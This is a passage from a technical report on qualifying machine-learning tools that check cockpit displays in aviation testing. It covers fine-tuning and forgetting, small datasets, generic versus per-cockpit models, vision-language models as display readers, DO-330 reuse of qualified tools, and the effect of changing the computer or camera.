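| Flag on the new display | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Harmless frame on the new display | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Flag on the old display | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The new display now works perfectly, and the tool misses every flag on the old one. All the old display's absence checks will pass.

EASA describes a common form of transfer learning in which developers freeze the early layers of the network, which detect edges and colours, and retrain only the final ones. This needs fewer images and limits the damage but does not prevent it. The damage in the example occurred even though the features stayed the same and only the last set of weights changed.

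Mixing old training images into the new ones protects better, because training then also penalizes errors on the old display. With only these two features, mixing would still fail, since the old flag and the harmless frame have the same values. The network would have to use another difference, such as the lettering. If the early layers are frozen and have no feature for that difference, the team needs two models.

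If both displays will use the fine-tuned weights, the team has to repeat the old display's whole test, including the inserted faults. The overall error rate can stay the same while the model gets much worse at recognizing one symbol. Suppose the old test set has 3,000 images, 60 for each of 50 symbols, and the old model makes 30 errors spread over many symbols. If the new model also makes 30 errors, but all of them are missed speed flags, the error rate is still 1% while recall for the speed flag has fallen to 50%. The team should run both models on the same images and look at every image that only the old model got right.

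### Training with few images

Most teams will have few images of a new cockpit, so published successes with small datasets are tempting. In *Robust Cockpit Panel Image Processing for Shape Analysis*, Chavali and Chandy (2026) combine a neural network with transfer learning to cope with scarce aviation data. They report 100% accuracy in classifying shapes from real cockpit panels, higher than that of rule-based geometric methods.

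The study's abstract doesn't give the number of test images, and the 100% accuracy means little without it. With 20 independent images, for example, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. The task is also much narrower than display checking, because a model can recognise every round and rectangular shape on a panel without determining which lights should be on. The study is a reason to try transfer learning, but it would be unwise to copy its accuracy figure into a qualification plan.

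The number of images can also mislead in the other direction. The 130 screenshots per system in the TargetFinder study contained roughly 9,500 labelled elements. But a flight display shows few flags at once, so a team with 130 images might have 130 examples of the altitude tape and three of a rare flag.

### One model for many cockpits, or one for each?

Barbano and colleagues, who developed ARTO, want to move away from separate weights for each camera and job. They plan to build a generic model for most mechanical controls and the main display symbols, and eventually for the main components of different cockpits. They also plan to fine-tune the text recognition model on common display text. They have already installed the vision system in prototype simulators for aeroplanes and helicopters, so they know how much work each new cockpit takes.

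Training one shared model on displays from several cockpits has a good technical case. A lever looks much the same in many cockpits, so labelling it again for each one wastes effort. Sharing helps even more with rare symbols. If ten cockpits each supplied 18 examples of a similar alert, the model would have 180 to learn from. Varied fonts and lighting should also make it harder for the network to rely on an accidental detail of one display.

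The results for desktop screens do not show whether a broad model loses accuracy on individual displays. The combined TargetFinder model had an F1 score of 0.885 on its four familiar sources. Separate models for Windows, Ubuntu and macOS, each tested on its own system, averaged about 0.83. The combined model's higher score is mildly encouraging for broad models, but that model was also tested on websites, so the scores are not directly comparable.

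The main argument for narrow models is that they are easier to test. A team can list the fonts, symbols and lighting of one display and collect images of each, but nobody can do this for transport aircraft cockpits in general. The natural test of a generic model is to leave one cockpit out of the training, measure the accuracy on it, and repeat this for each cockpit in turn. The sample size is then the number of cockpits. If the model meets its requirements on all five cockpits, it could still fail on up to 45% of similar cockpits, at 95% confidence. With ten cockpits the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 cockpits. These limits also assume that the cockpits are a random sample, but in practice they are the ones that customers had.

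Narrow models are also easier to maintain. If ten displays share one model and each display needs a retraining once a year, the team has to retest all ten displays after every retraining. That makes 100 display tests a year, instead of ten with separate models. The team can run fewer tests by combining the changes into one annual release, but then a display that changed in February may have to wait until December for an updated model.

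The team can resolve much of this dispute by separating what the model trains on from what the scope permits. A model trained on images from 20 cockpits can have a scope limited to one display. For most teams, the best arrangement seems to be to start with a generic model, freeze a version for each display, and add a display to the scope only after testing that version on it. The broad training data then saves labelling work without requiring anyone to trust claims about untested cockpits. Generic models are also better suited to finding a button than to deciding what its light means.

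### Vision-language models as display readers

A general vision-language model gives written answers to plain-language questions about an image. It could make moving the tool to another display much easier, because the team would write a new question instead of labelling images. It might also describe a symbol that a conventional detector has no class for.

The team would still have to test the model on the new display, with the same inserted faults as any other tool. A model that has learned what cockpit screens usually look like may report a plausible value where the screen shows a wrong one, much as dictionary correction repairs a misspelling. A question like "Does the display show 200 knots?" can make this worse because it contains the expected answer. It is safer to ask what speed the display shows and let an ordinary program compare the reply with the expected state.

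The answer may also vary when the team repeats the question with the same image. The team can measure this variation by repeating runs, and some settings reduce it. A hosted model is a bigger problem because its supplier may replace it at any time. The tool would then change without any action by the team, and all its test results would come from the model that was replaced. A display checker therefore needs a fixed version of the model, preferably on the team's own computer.

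EASA left generative AI to later issues of its guidance, but its 2024 provisions for ready-made models are still a useful test. An applicant should analyse whether the model's functions suit the task, deactivate the functions it does not use, and build its own test set. The supplier's documentation can replace some evidence about training if it is good enough. PaddleOCR, which ARTO uses as supplied, could probably meet these conditions, since it only reads text. Deactivating unused functions is hard to define for a model that answers any question about any picture. Fixing the questions and accepting only answers from a short list would limit how the tool uses the model, although the model would be as general as before.

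For now, a vision-language model is probably most useful where its errors do little harm. It could suggest labels for a person to correct, or flag unfamiliar symbols on a new display for an engineer. A high score on photographs of gauges would not justify wider use, because it would not measure the false pass rate on the team's own screen.

### Reusing a tool that is already qualified

DO-330 has a section on previously qualified tools, which Pothon divides into three situations.

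| Situation | What DO-330 asks for, according to Pothon |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | The team confirms that the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same, and that the required qualification level is no higher |
| The operational environment has changed | An impact analysis, which may be limited to whether the developer's test environment still represents the user's, and to the user's own verification and validation |
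| The tool has changed | An impact analysis that identifies what the team has to verify again |

Pothon's example of a changed environment is a new workstation, which the user can deal with without the tool's developer. A new display is harder to classify. If the model stays the same, the tool has not changed, but the operational requirements have, because they name the display. On a strict reading, the team cannot treat this as reuse without change. It should revise and re-review the requirements, and repeat the tests and validation for the new display. Fine-tuning the weights clearly changes the tool, even if the code stays the same. The safest policy is to treat a new message list or threshold as a change to the tool too.

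A different aircraft also requires a new qualification claim, but some of the earlier work can carry over. Pothon reports that DO-330's supporting material suggests packaging the data that depend on the user separately from the rest. For a display checker, the reusable package could include the description of the voting rule, but not the scope or the display's test results.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) adds a rule for older verification tools that a company qualified under DO-178B. If the new project needs only TQL-5 and the tool or its environment has changed, the company should analyse the impact, and can then either verify the tool again under its old process or requalify it under DO-330. If the project needs TQL-4, the company should requalify the tool under DO-330 in any case.

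*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) examines reuse through impact analysis, with a case study of automated test equipment that a company developed in-house. For conventional equipment, the analysis can save a lot of work because an engineer can trace the changed lines of code to the functions that use them and retest only those. Fine-tuning may change millions of weights at once, and no one can trace them to particular symbols, so the team will usually have to retest every check in the scope.

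### When the computer changes

Another laboratory may test the same display but run the tool on a different computer. Barbano and colleagues developed their software on a machine with an RTX 4090 graphics card. On a different card, small rounding differences might change a flag's score from 0.501 to 0.499, which would put it below the threshold.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, EASA's guidance on trained components in aviation systems requires an impact analysis whenever the development environment or the platform that runs the model changes. The analysis determines which objectives the applicant must assess again, and an earlier certification does not carry over automatically. For a new platform, EASA expects no new data collection or labelling, but the applicant must repeat much of the work of implementing and verifying the model.

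These provisions are guidance for airborne systems and other operational uses of AI in aviation, such as air traffic control. They do not bind a team with a ground test tool, for which the relevant rule is DO-330's on a changed environment. Under either, a sensible test is to run the team's stored test images on the old and new computers and compare every score and verdict. If the scores never differ by more than 0.002, only detections within 0.002 of the threshold might change verdict, and the team can inspect those individually.

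This comparison does not work for a new camera, because the stored images come from the old one. The team then has to film the display again, including the inserted faults, even if the new camera is better.
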